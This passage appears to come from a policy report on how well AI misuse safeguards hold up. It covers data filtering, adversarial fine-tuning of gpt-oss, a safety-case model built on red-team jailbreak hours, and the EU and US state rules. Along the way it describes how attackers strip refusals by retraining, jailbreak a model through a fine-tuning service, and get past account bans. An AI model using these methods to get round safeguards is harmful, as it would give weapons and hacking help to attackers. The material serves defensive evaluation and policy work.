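Booster succeeded on Qwen3-8B at a tiny attack budget. It might be useful for protecting against a careless user whose data contains a few bad examples. But it would be wrong to call the model "tamper resistant" without giving the budget, because an attacker who can run 64 steps can almost certainly run more.

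A budget in training steps also misses attackers who don't train the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) re-tested TAR and a method designed to make a model destroy its own abilities when someone retrains it for harm. Two known attacks that involve no retraining succeeded between 16% and 96% of the time, depending on the model and the test questions. A threshold should therefore limit the attacker's total effort and let the attacker choose the method.

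*TamperBench* has two main limits. Most of the models it tests are small (8 billion parameters or fewer), although the two larger ones did no better. It also tests whether models refuse, not whether they lack the relevant knowledge, so its results don't apply to models that never learned the material.

### Filtering the training data

The best evidence for ignorance as a safeguard comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They removed biology documents that could help with weapons from the training data. A list of keywords flagged the documents, and in some versions a classifier then checked them and kept the harmless ones. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train a model.

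The researchers measured the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions on related but fairly harmless biology. Always picking the longest answer would have scored 46%, compared with 25% from guessing, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone and ran a second version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they lost no measurable ability in other subjects.

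The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the defences added after training could withstand. Retraining on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful material.

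The 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, or 34 chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour, that is about $100, a tenth of what RAND's weakest class of attacker can spend on one operation. O'Brien and colleagues think the more important cost is collecting good training data. Another team had spent more than $200,000 making the dataset used in the attack and its test questions, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. O'Brien and colleagues did not release the documents their filter had removed, presumably because an attacker could easily train on them. Casper and colleagues, several of whom worked on both papers, say it is still unclear how much of an obstacle the data would be.

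OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) found that gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data the company had not cut back in this way. This is weak evidence against filtering, because a model can still learn biology from the data that remains, and because the two models also differed in other ways, whereas *Deep Ignorance* compared models of identical design. The gpt-oss result is compatible with the *Deep Ignorance* result if filtering works only when it removes nearly everything relevant.

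Filtering seems to work better for precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents. It does much less to stop a model from being abusive or too willing to comply, and models with examples of such behaviour filtered out have sometimes been easier to manipulate. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the *Financial Times* that filtering could leave a model too "naive" to notice malicious use. That worry is reasonable for a hosted model, which can protect people by recognising a bad request, but it matters less once an attacker has the weights and can remove the refusal anyway. Hacking knowledge is harder to filter because it is largely the same knowledge people need to secure software.

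### When the attacker supplies the missing information

A filtered model can withstand 10,000 steps of retraining and still help an attacker who pastes a scientific paper into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when they could read the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking stopped them from using the text, but none of the defences held when the attacker both retrained the model and supplied the text.

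This doesn't necessarily mean that filtering failed. An attacker who already has the paper may gain little from the model, and O'Brien and colleagues similarly point out that a person can use a search engine directly. They also wrote the questions so that a non-expert with the abstract would find them trivial. The test therefore shows that a model trained without this knowledge can look up an answer in a paragraph, but not that it could find the right 50 papers, identify where they disagree and turn them into a working plan.

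Filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data may still hinder an attacker who gives the model a search tool, because a beginner may not know what to search for or which source to trust. Human experts search their own fields better than outsiders do, so a model trained on a subject should have a similar advantage over one that wasn't. Casper and colleagues find this intuitive but know of no direct test on large models. Any such advantage could shrink as models become better at general science, since a strong model might work out dangerous facts from harmless ones.

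The useful quantity is the capability gain,

success(person + model + sources) − success(person + same sources).

A claim of tamper resistance should state how much retraining the model withstood and what the attacker may give it. Testing a filtered model without sources can make it look safer than it is. If the test does include sources, it also needs a comparison group, because evaluators can otherwise credit the model with information from the sources and overestimate the danger. For an open-weight model, the realistic case includes a search tool, because nobody can stop users from connecting one.

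A company that keeps its weights private can make use of this weakness. It could serve a filtered model to everyone and give vetted biologists access to a database of the material that was filtered out. A thief who took only the weights would get the filtered model without the database.

### Testing the worst case before release

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI assumed that attackers would remove the model's refusals and tested how dangerous it would be without them. Wallace and colleagues considered an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least $1 million, who could retrain the model extensively but couldn't build one like it from scratch. They retrained gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly 0% while preserving its other abilities. Then they trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology, where it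 could use a web browser, and in hacking.

OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a model it had judged to be below "High", the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats or do comparable damage in other areas. In OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the rest. On tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, the two models were about level on average. Retraining hardly improved gpt-oss's hacking, and in simulated networks it completed none of the attacks without hints. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the model had not reached High in biology or hacking, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

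This is a sounder basis for releasing weights than any refusal rate, because it doesn't depend on a safeguard that attackers can remove. But it assumes that OpenAI's own test attackers were at least as good as later ones will be. They had OpenAI's best training methods, which few outsiders could match in 2025. However, their training data was limited, their tools were simple, and they didn't try adding back the biology documents that the filter had removed. Someone with better tools in 2027 can still modify the same weights.

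Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models and found that on most of the biology tests, one of them already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. They had not retrained the other models, so the comparison probably overstated what gpt-oss added. This is reassuring about a single release, but small increases can add up over a series. If each of ten releases scores three points higher than the last, every developer can truthfully say that its own model changed little, although the score has risen by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues give essentially this warning and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

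Few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example. In March 2026 Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial retraining tests before release. A person close to Meta told the *Financial Times* that the company assesses its open models first and holds back any that pose a "catastrophic" risk without sufficient mitigations, but outsiders can't easily rely on an undisclosed assessment.

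### Whether to restrict release

The simplest argument for restricting open release is that nobody can reverse a release, while better attacks keep appearing. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, want developers to open a model only when credible evidence shows that they can mitigate its risks, and to allow more openness for less dangerous models. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, would limit the release of models with high-risk abilities. They see no technical obstacle to withholding weights, but they rate models that nobody can fine-tune for dangerous purposes as low in technical readiness, meaning that no working prototype exists.

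Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, replies that restricting open weights may just move the risk somewhere less visible. Most countries can't train a frontier model, and only 39 host public cloud regions, so for many of them open weights are among the few ways to run advanced AI under their own control. If Western developers stop publishing weights, users may turn to foreign providers or unsupervised copies. Gomes points to DeepSeek, which built a strong open-weight model despite US restrictions on chip exports, and to a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million in restricted chips. He adds that a hosted model's safeguards are also vulnerable if customers can fine-tune it. In a 2024 experiment he cites, researchers compromised the safeguards of an OpenAI model through the company's own fine-tuning service, using ten examples and less than $0.20.

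The last point is weaker than it sounds, because a company that sells fine-tuning can inspect the data, keep running its classifiers on the resulting model and close the account. It can't do any of this once someone has downloaded the weights. Gomes's evidence about chips and cloud services is better, but it mostly concerns governments and businesses that want AI for ordinary purposes, so it doesn't establish that someone seeking help with a weapon would find an equally good model elsewhere. Gomes proposes building safeguards into the chips that run the models, but Barnett and colleagues rate that technology as low in readiness too.

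Whether to withhold a model's weights depends largely on how the model compares with the best one already available for download. If an equally capable open-weight model exists, withholding another mainly hurts researchers and legitimate users, who lose the chance to study and adapt it. If the new model would be the first to give beginners serious help with a pathogen, withholding it denies attackers that help until someone else publishes a similar one. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed models by six to twelve months, so one company's restraint may not delay attackers for long. A delay of that length would help more in cybersecurity, where defenders could use it to patch flaws, than in biology.

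Developers can also release a model in stages, giving access to a limited group before publishing the weights. This lets them see some misuse while they can still withhold the weights. It can't reveal what people will do to the weights years later, so a developer would still need a worst-case test before publishing them.

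## From test results to a judgement that a safeguard is sufficient

A developer that keeps its weights on its own servers can rely on its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model, but it has to work out how much protection they provide. Suppose a red-team expert needs 30 hours to find a universal jailbreak. Whether 30 hours is enough depends on how many people would try, how long they would persist and how much damage they could do, none of which the test measured.

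*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how an imaginary developer could fill this gap. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low in a stated setting. The developer argues that its model adds less than a fixed amount of expected harm, T, which it could state in deaths or dollars a year. The argument covers only novices, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. It counts a project as an attempt only if the person spends more than two weeks on it.

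### Turning hours into attackers

Experts on the threat first write a set of requests that a novice would need answered. Each red-teamer then tries to get as many answers as possible, and the developer records how the time spent grows with the number of answers obtained.

The developer tells red-teamers when it would have banned their accounts and adds a penalty to their time. It doesn't ban them because they would then have less time to look for jailbreaks. A separate team works out the size of the penalty by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. Experts then adjust it for methods the team can't legally use, such as buying a stolen identity.

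Suppose an attacker would put 100 requests to an unprotected model, at five a day, and finish in 20 days. Red-teamers need 20 extra days to get the same answers past the safeguards, and would have lost ten accounts along the way. If each new account takes three days to set up, the attacker needs 20 + 20 + 30 = 70 days to get as far as they would have got in 20. Clymer and colleagues write this as

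p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q),

where p is the chance of success after a given time, with safeguards (post) or without them (pre). The attacker makes r requests, at a rate of Q a day if nothing gets in the way, and E(r) is the time it takes to evade the safeguards for all of them. In the example, r/Q is 20 days and E(r) is 50.

The delay stops people only if they give up. Experts therefore estimate how long attackers would be willing to keep going. If 200 people a year would persist for 20 days but only ten of them would persist for 70, the safeguards stop 95%. The full model is less abrupt, because the chance of success rises gradually with time:

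expected harm per year = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the average damage from a success, and f(t) describes how attackers' patience varies. The integral is the average chance of success across patient and impatient attackers. To find the risk that the model adds, the developer calculates the expected harm with the protected model available and subtracts the expected harm with no model.

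### One severe event in a hundred years

To continue the invented example, suppose that each of the ten attackers who get through adds a 0.1% chance of a severe event. The added risk is

200 × (1 − 0.95) × 0.001 = 0.01 events a year,

or one a century. If the developer's limit is 0.001 events a year, only one attacker a year can be allowed through, so the safeguards have to stop 99.5%.

All three inputs are uncertain, but by different amounts. The ranges below are hypothetical, like the rest of the example, and each row changes one input while keeping the others fixed.

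| Input | Best guess | Range | Severe events a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would-be attackers a year | 200 | 100 to 400 | 0.005 to 0.02 |
| Share stopped | 95% | 97% to 93% | 0.006 to 0.014 |
| Chance that a success leads to a severe event | 0.1% | 0.01% to 1% | 0.001 to 0.1 |

The chance of a severe event affects the result more than any other input. At the bottom of its range, the safeguards already meet the limit, while at the top they miss it by a factor of 100. This chance is also something nobody can observe. A developer can test its safeguards and roughly estimate the number of attackers from the accounts it flags, but it can't wait for disasters to find out how often they happen. It would also learn little from a decade without one, which would happen about 90% of the time if the true risk were 0.01 events a year and 99% of the time if it were 0.001.

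The 95% drop, from 200 attackers to ten, is also less certain than it looks. The red-teamers measured the time needed to evade the safeguards, but experts guessed how many attackers would keep trying for that long. A developer could avoid those guesses by counting how many testers give up. But to show a 99.5% stop rate with 95% confidence, it would need about 600 testers who behave like real attackers, and all of them would have to fail. Anthropic's large test in 2025 had 183 active participants.

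### After the release

Because new jailbreaks can make the risk estimate out of date, Clymer and colleagues have their hypothetical developer follow three policies. It doesn't release a model whose estimated risk is above T. After release, red-teamers keep attacking the model, for months if necessary, and search social media and black markets for jailbreaks that a novice could find or buy. If the updated estimate is on course to exceed T, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

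The one-month deadline for a developer to react was chosen arbitrarily, then checked with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. Risk took three months to pass the limit because attackers still needed time to finish their projects, so a developer that reacted within a month would have acted in time.

The result depends on how long the projects take. In the invented example, an attacker with a working jailbreak needs only 20 days, so anyone who started in the first ten days of the month could finish before the developer reacted. That is about five people (200 × 10/365 ≈ 5.5), who together add 0.0055 expected events, more than five times the annual limit. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't yet handle threats this fast. It also works poorly when a few answers are enough to do serious damage, which is more likely in hacking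 than in building a biological weapon.

### "Strong" arguments and "sufficiently" small risks

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's published framework contains a number like T. The table compares Anthropic's current policy with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Anthropic's test applies to models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and OpenAI's applies to models at its "High" capability level.

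| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Test | A "strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, such as thousands of deaths |
| Evidence | A Risk Report every three to six months on the models' abilities, the safeguards and the remaining risk | A Safeguards Report that matches each route to harm with safeguards, their effectiveness and the remaining risk |
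| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse the decision |
| If the safeguards fall short | Firm promises to delay depend on what competitors are doing | No release until they are sufficient; the advisory group can recommend more tests, better safeguards or a narrower release |

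Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from February 2025, came closer to the method of Clymer and colleagues. It made general release conditional on a safety case, but the company's own governance body decided whether the case was adequate.

Anthropic's test is weaker than it appears because the company presents it as a recommendation for the whole industry. For its own models, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its ASL-3 measures, which it expects, but doesn't guarantee, will pass the test. Williams and Freund explain that the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. Anthropic now promises to delay a model that could automate its own research if the company clearly leads its competitors, and only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It argues that if a careful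 company pauses alone, the least careful ones set the pace. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

OpenAI's framework lets it relax its requirements if another company releases an equally dangerous model with weaker protections, provided that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk. OpenAI must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's. Anthropic requires approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, when a decision to go ahead relies heavily on a comparison with competitors. These rules make it harder to use a competitor's weak safeguards as an excuse, but under either framework a model could still pass because a competitor's safeguards were worse.

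The wording of both tests leaves a lot to judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on OpenAI's framework, says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". OpenAI plans to set an effectiveness threshold for each safeguard, but the framework gives only examples of what to measure, such as how quickly the company patches a known jailbreak. Two careful people could disagree about whether a 95% stop rate sufficiently minimizes the risk, and the framework gives them no way to resolve the disagreement.

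Even the more definite rules proved hard to apply. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt development of a model at the "Critical" level, above High, until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate. In August 2026, the company thought Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it paused a significant share of the work on Astra but continued the parts that met new, stricter security requirements. OpenAI could reasonably argue that it was writing the missing standard, but it also wrote that it needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework, so the criteria changed while it was assessing Astra.

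### Restricting access instead

A developer can pass OpenAI's test without robust safeguards. For each route to harm, it can argue that users can't get the dangerous help, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that the people with access won't misuse the model. OpenAI calls the last argument "trust-based access", and evidence for it might include identity checks, an existing relationship with the customer, and experience from releasing the model to gradually larger groups.

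Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or attack well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. Defenders want the same abilities. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI planned to have government agencies and independent safety organisations evaluate its cyber abilities. It also planned to give a small group of testers access to the advanced cyber functions first, which suggests that it wasn't ready to rely on refusals and classifiers alone to keep those functions from attackers.

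In the invented example, restricting access reduces the number of attackers and leaves the stop rate unchanged. If vetting keeps out 90% of them, 20 remain, and

20 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.001,

which meets the limit with the original 95% safeguard. This can be much easier than raising the stop rate to 99.5%.

The calculation changes if vetted users also get a version with fewer refusals, which is often the purpose of vetting them. An attacker who steals such an account may have no safeguards left to evade. One attacker with unrestricted access adds as much risk as 20 who face safeguards that stop 95% of them. The developer therefore has to verify its customers' identities and protect their accounts, and it still has to prevent theft of the weights. Vetting can also exclude legitimate defenders, such as a small company or an independent researcher that can't prove it is trustworthy.

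Governments and other companies can reduce the damage from a successful attack, for example by patching critical infrastructure. If a safeguard stops 95% of attacks, halving the chance that a successful attack leads to a severe event would lower the risk as much as raising the stop rate to 97.5%. Clymer and colleagues' model can include such measures, although their safety case doesn't rely on them.

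### How far to trust the estimate

People who sign up for a paid red-teaming exercise may have little in common with someone planning a mass killing. Clymer and colleagues want red-teamers to be better at breaking safeguards than attackers, rather than similar to them, so that the test overestimates the danger. Their hypothetical developer hires people with a record of breaking safeguards, pays them large bonuses for success and excludes anyone who owns shares in the company. Red-teamers can also try the requests in any order, starting with the easiest, whereas an attacker would need particular answers at particular times.

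This is a good reply for novices working alone, but less so for professional criminals or states, which may be more skilled than the red team. The model assumes that a new jailbreak doesn't change the number of attempts, though an easy method might well attract people who would not otherwise have tried. It also assumes that attackers make the same requests to a protected AI system as to an unprotected one. A sensible attacker would take the questions that the protected system refuses to a search engine or a weaker competitor, and might need far fewer than 70 days.

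The lack of data on severe events is harder to overcome. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's training guidelines called safety cases an "aspirational north star". The company conceded that safety cases are difficult to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

Clymer and colleagues choose pessimistic values wherever the true value is unknown, but the effects of several such choices multiply. Doubling the number of attackers, the share who get through and the chance of a severe event turns 0.01 events a year into 0.08. A developer would then estimate its risk at 80 times the limit, when its best guess was ten times. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious estimates could "cry wolf" and burden companies for no benefit. A developer should at least publish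 its best guess next to the pessimistic estimate, so that readers can see how much of the result comes from caution.

The model is more reliable for comparing options than for estimating absolute risk. Raising the stop rate from 95% to 99.5% cuts the added risk by a factor of ten whether the chance of a severe event is 0.01% or 1%, because that chance cancels out of the comparison. Even with little idea of the absolute risk, a developer can therefore use the calculation to choose between a better classifier and stricter vetting, but not to show that the risk is below T.

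That uncertainty matters more when the company that wants to sell the model also chooses the numbers. At both Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive has a decisive say in whether the evidence is good enough, and a small change to an unobservable input could turn a fail into a pass. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes flexibility as the fundamental design principle of Anthropic's rewritten policy. Flexibility is useful when the science is immature, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to show that the company has broken a promise.

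The companies have some evidence that their internal reviews have consequences. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed that the company had introduced safety cases and was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. This was a costly decision, and a company that always approved its own products would not have made it. But outsiders can see only the decisions to hold a model back, not how close the released models came to being held back.

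Outside review is the better answer, and a written safety case makes it easier because a reviewer can dispute a particular claim or number. OpenAI plans to use outside testers where it thinks a release warrants them and good ones are available. Under Anthropic's more detailed rules, reviewers with no financial interest in the company see a nearly complete version of the Risk Report and publish their comments. A full review is mandatory only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, or if the report covers a model that could automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information.

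Anthropic thinks third parties should ideally decide which developers have to make such arguments and whether the arguments are adequate. Under its current policy, a reviewer can publicly disagree with a Risk Report, but the company can still release the model.

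## What AI laws now require of safeguards and weight security

The AI laws that the European Union and three US states have adopted mostly let developers decide how much protection a model needs before release. The state laws require developers to describe their safeguards and then do what they described, and Illinois will add a yearly audit in 2028. The closest thing to a robustness threshold is in an EU code of practice, which describes the attackers that weight security has to stop but has no equivalent for jailbreaks.

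### "Adequate" protection in the EU

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Article 55(1)(d) requires developers to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Other parts of the article require adversarial testing and the mitigation of systemic risks. The Act doesn't specify an attacker to defend against or a pass mark for any of these duties. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the Act gives relatively little attention to malicious misuse of AI agents, whereas the accompanying code of practice requires extensive measures against it.

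Independent experts drafted that code, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Under Article 55(2), signatories can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, while other developers have to find some other adequate way. The duties themselves began in August 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide from a non-profit, explains that the Commission could enforce them only from August 2, 2026, by requesting information, getting access to models or recalling them. (The EU has since postponed its rules for "high-risk" AI systems, but those are a separate category.)

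### What counts as "sufficiently robust"

The Code's safety and security chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires safety mitigations to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks.

Mitigations are robust enough if they make the systemic risks acceptable, and risks are acceptable if they meet criteria that the developer writes and justifies in a document it sends to the EU's AI Office. For the main risks, including weapons and cyberattacks, the criteria must include measurable tiers, but these describe the model's capabilities rather than how long its safeguards withstand attack. The developer therefore chooses the pass mark for a jailbreak test, much as Anthropic did under its ASL-3 Standard.

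The Code does limit that choice by requiring the developer to leave a safety margin that allows for people circumventing its safeguards. The more a developer relies on a safeguard, the more thoroughly it must also test that safeguard. A developer that considers its model safe only because classifiers block questions about pathogens has to test those classifiers much harder than one whose model has little knowledge of biology. A developer's testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it.

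Outside evaluators normally take part too, unless the developer can't find qualified ones or the new model is about as safe as an earlier one. The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. That is about 160 working hours per tester, including time to design the test and analyse the results. AISI's experts have found universal jailbreaks in six or seven hours, so 20 days should be ample time to expose a weak safeguard.

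The developer then writes a Model Report, which is close to a safety case. It justifies the developer's view that the risks are acceptable and lists the conditions under which that justification would fail. If something materially undermines the justification, as a widely shared universal jailbreak presumably would, the developer has to update the report within "a reasonable amount of time". The AI Office doesn't approve models in advance, since it can receive the report as late as the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the developer sends an interim version.

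The Code mentions fine-tuning attacks and requires mitigations to be robust enough for the way a model is released, so developers of open-weight models could hardly rely on refusal training alone. They would have to argue that the model is acceptably safe without refusals, for instance because it never learned the dangerous material or because a worst-case test like OpenAI's found little danger.

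The Code also protects some of the people who attack safeguards to test them. Signatories must give selected independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who test a model and publish their findings. In return, evaluators must not endanger the public or misuse customers' data, and they must follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. Because developers set the selection criteria, the Code does less for researchers whom no company has selected.

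### How SL3 disappeared from the Code

The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) would have required signatories to meet "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent", where SL3 is one of RAND's security levels. The final text mentions RAND's report only as an example of guidance that a developer might compare itself with.

| | Third draft | Final text |
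|---|---|---|
| Named level | SL3 or equivalent | None |
| Outside attackers | Well-resourced, motivated non-state groups | Non-state groups roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million |
| Insiders | Yes, both people and AI systems | The same |
| Stronger attackers | Higher goals such as SL4 or SL5, as detailed measures specify | Other "expected threat actors", given the model's current and future abilities |
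| Protected things | Unreleased weights, plus training data, code and algorithmic insights | Models and their physical infrastructure |

The Code dropped SL3 but largely kept the attacker that SL3 should stop. RAND calls this class of attacker OC3 and describes it as ten professionals with several months and a budget of a million dollars, which the Code gives as a million euros. Signatories must plan for this attacker. Each writes its own "Security Goal", which has to name the threats it plans for, "including" non-state external threats and insiders. The Code's glossary defines "including" as introducing the minimum, so a signatory can't decide to plan only for hobbyists.

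Describing the attacker this way instead of citing SL3 makes sense because RAND could revise its levels at any time and never meant its benchmarks to be a compliance regime.

The bigger loss was in verification. RAND's benchmark for SL3 calls for an elite external team to look for ways to break in. The Code requires outside security reviews if the developer's own expertise is inadequate, and "as appropriate" to the risk, so a developer confident in its expertise might conclude that it doesn't need one. The Code also calls for frequent red-teaming, but the developer's own staff could do it.

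An appendix lists the security measures that signatories should take. Some of them RAND reserved for SL4, such as testing employees' integrity and, where appropriate, using chips that protect the weights while the model runs. Signatories also have to keep a register of every copy of the weights and encrypt them with at least 256-bit security. That threshold is demanding compared with the 40-bit keys that were enough for copyright law, but it applies to only one component of security, and encryption doesn't stop an engineer who already has the key. Signatories can replace most of the listed measures with others that achieve the same objective, as long as they justify the change in the Model Report.

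The security commitment doesn't apply to a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one open-weight model, presumably because a thief would gain nothing by stealing a model worse than one available for free. That makes sense if the open model is better at everything. But a model that is slightly worse overall and much better at hacking would still be worth stealing, and the exemption includes no method for comparing such models. As with jailbreak severity ratings, the baseline moves whenever someone publishes a stronger model.

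Until the Commission or a court interprets "sufficiently robust", two signatories with similar models could reasonably disagree about what it requires. They would have much less room to disagree about which attackers, at a minimum, they must protect their model weights against.

### Three states with nearly the same text

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. Bullock (2026) describes the transparency provisions of all three laws as substantially identical in *Congress Should Do Something*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues in its summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026),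 that the three laws together amount to a national standard because developers will offer the same models everywhere.

Each law requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they manage catastrophic risks. The Senate's version of the Illinois bill, *SB0315*, lists what the framework must cover, including "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". The list also includes how the developer reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" before deploying a model and how it uses third parties to assess their effectiveness. It doesn't specify an attacker, a number of hours or a success rate, and it doesn't mention jailbreaks or retraining.

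The stronger duty is for developers to follow their own frameworks. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the wording as "develop, implement, comply with, and publicly post", and California's law is similar. This turns a company's voluntary promises into legal obligations, but it also makes vague promises safer for the company than specific ones.

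Suppose one developer promises in its framework that experts will need at least 100 hours to find a universal jailbreak, while another promises only to apply suitable mitigations. If testers break both models in 50 hours, the first developer has arguably violated the law and the second hasn't. The second would probably comply even if its safeguards lasted ten minutes. Bullock reports that, similarly, xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a barebones framework, and that California has no realistic way to make it provide as much detail as its competitors do. Bullock still thinks the law's light touch is good on the whole.

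New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill in 2025, which barred developers from deploying a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments then brought the text close to California's law. But New York's law gives the state's Department of Financial Services some power to make rules, which could add more specific requirements. Bullock doubts, for practical and constitutional reasons, that a state financial regulator could supervise Californian software companies as rigorously as the federal government could.

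The laws also require developers to report critical safety incidents. In California, a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service quietly copied a model, the developer would probably not have to report it, even though the public is least likely to hear about this kind of theft. Signatories of the EU Code must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights, within five days of learning that their model was involved.

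### Auditing the developer's own promises

Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Parts of the law take effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit requirements begin a year later.

An audit of this kind can check whether a company follows its own framework. If the framework promises that the weights never leave secure servers, an auditor could find copies on researchers' laptops, where Thiergart said companies sometimes kept them. But if the framework itself is weak, an auditor checking compliance can only confirm that the company follows it.

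The law also doesn't set a clear standard for the audit's quality. According to Bullock, the audit should be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and the auditor needs "demonstrated competence". Financial auditors have had such standards for decades, but there is no agreed way to judge a jailbreak test yet. Illinois gave no agency explicit power to specify the details. Because the developer chooses and pays the auditor, Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble, with only the uncertain prospect of later lawsuits to discourage developers from hiring an auditor who will approve anything.

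California passed two laws about auditors in September 2026. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from the news organisation's bill tracker, describes the first as a law on registering AI auditors. The second, SB 813, covers "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. It gives a state agency until January 1, 2028, to develop criteria for choosing these organizations (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). Customers may pay them market rates, but payment cannot depend on the result.

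SB 813 doesn't set a robustness threshold, though it might eventually help produce one. Organisations that apply must propose the benchmarks and methods they would use, and the agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies to help identify standards. No developer has to hire one of these organisations, which is why the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary.

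### What a developer gains by meeting a standard

Companies have more reason to meet a voluntary standard if doing so helps them in court. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that under an earlier version of the bill, private bodies would have certified models, and courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. The presumption was rebuttable, so an injured person could still have won by proving otherwise.

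The enacted text is much weaker. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor performed an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. For example, if a criminal jailbreaks a model and uses it to shut down a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer, the developer can tell the jury about its audit. But the hospital doesn't have to overcome the presumption that the developer's certificate would have created under the earlier version.

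The wording also refers to any audit that someone has performed, whether or not the developer passed it. A report that warned of weak classifiers could therefore help the hospital more than the developer, especially if the developer ignored it. Under SB 813, failing to meet a standard doesn't by itself create liability, so a developer can avoid producing that evidence by never hiring an auditor, which reduces the incentive to be audited.

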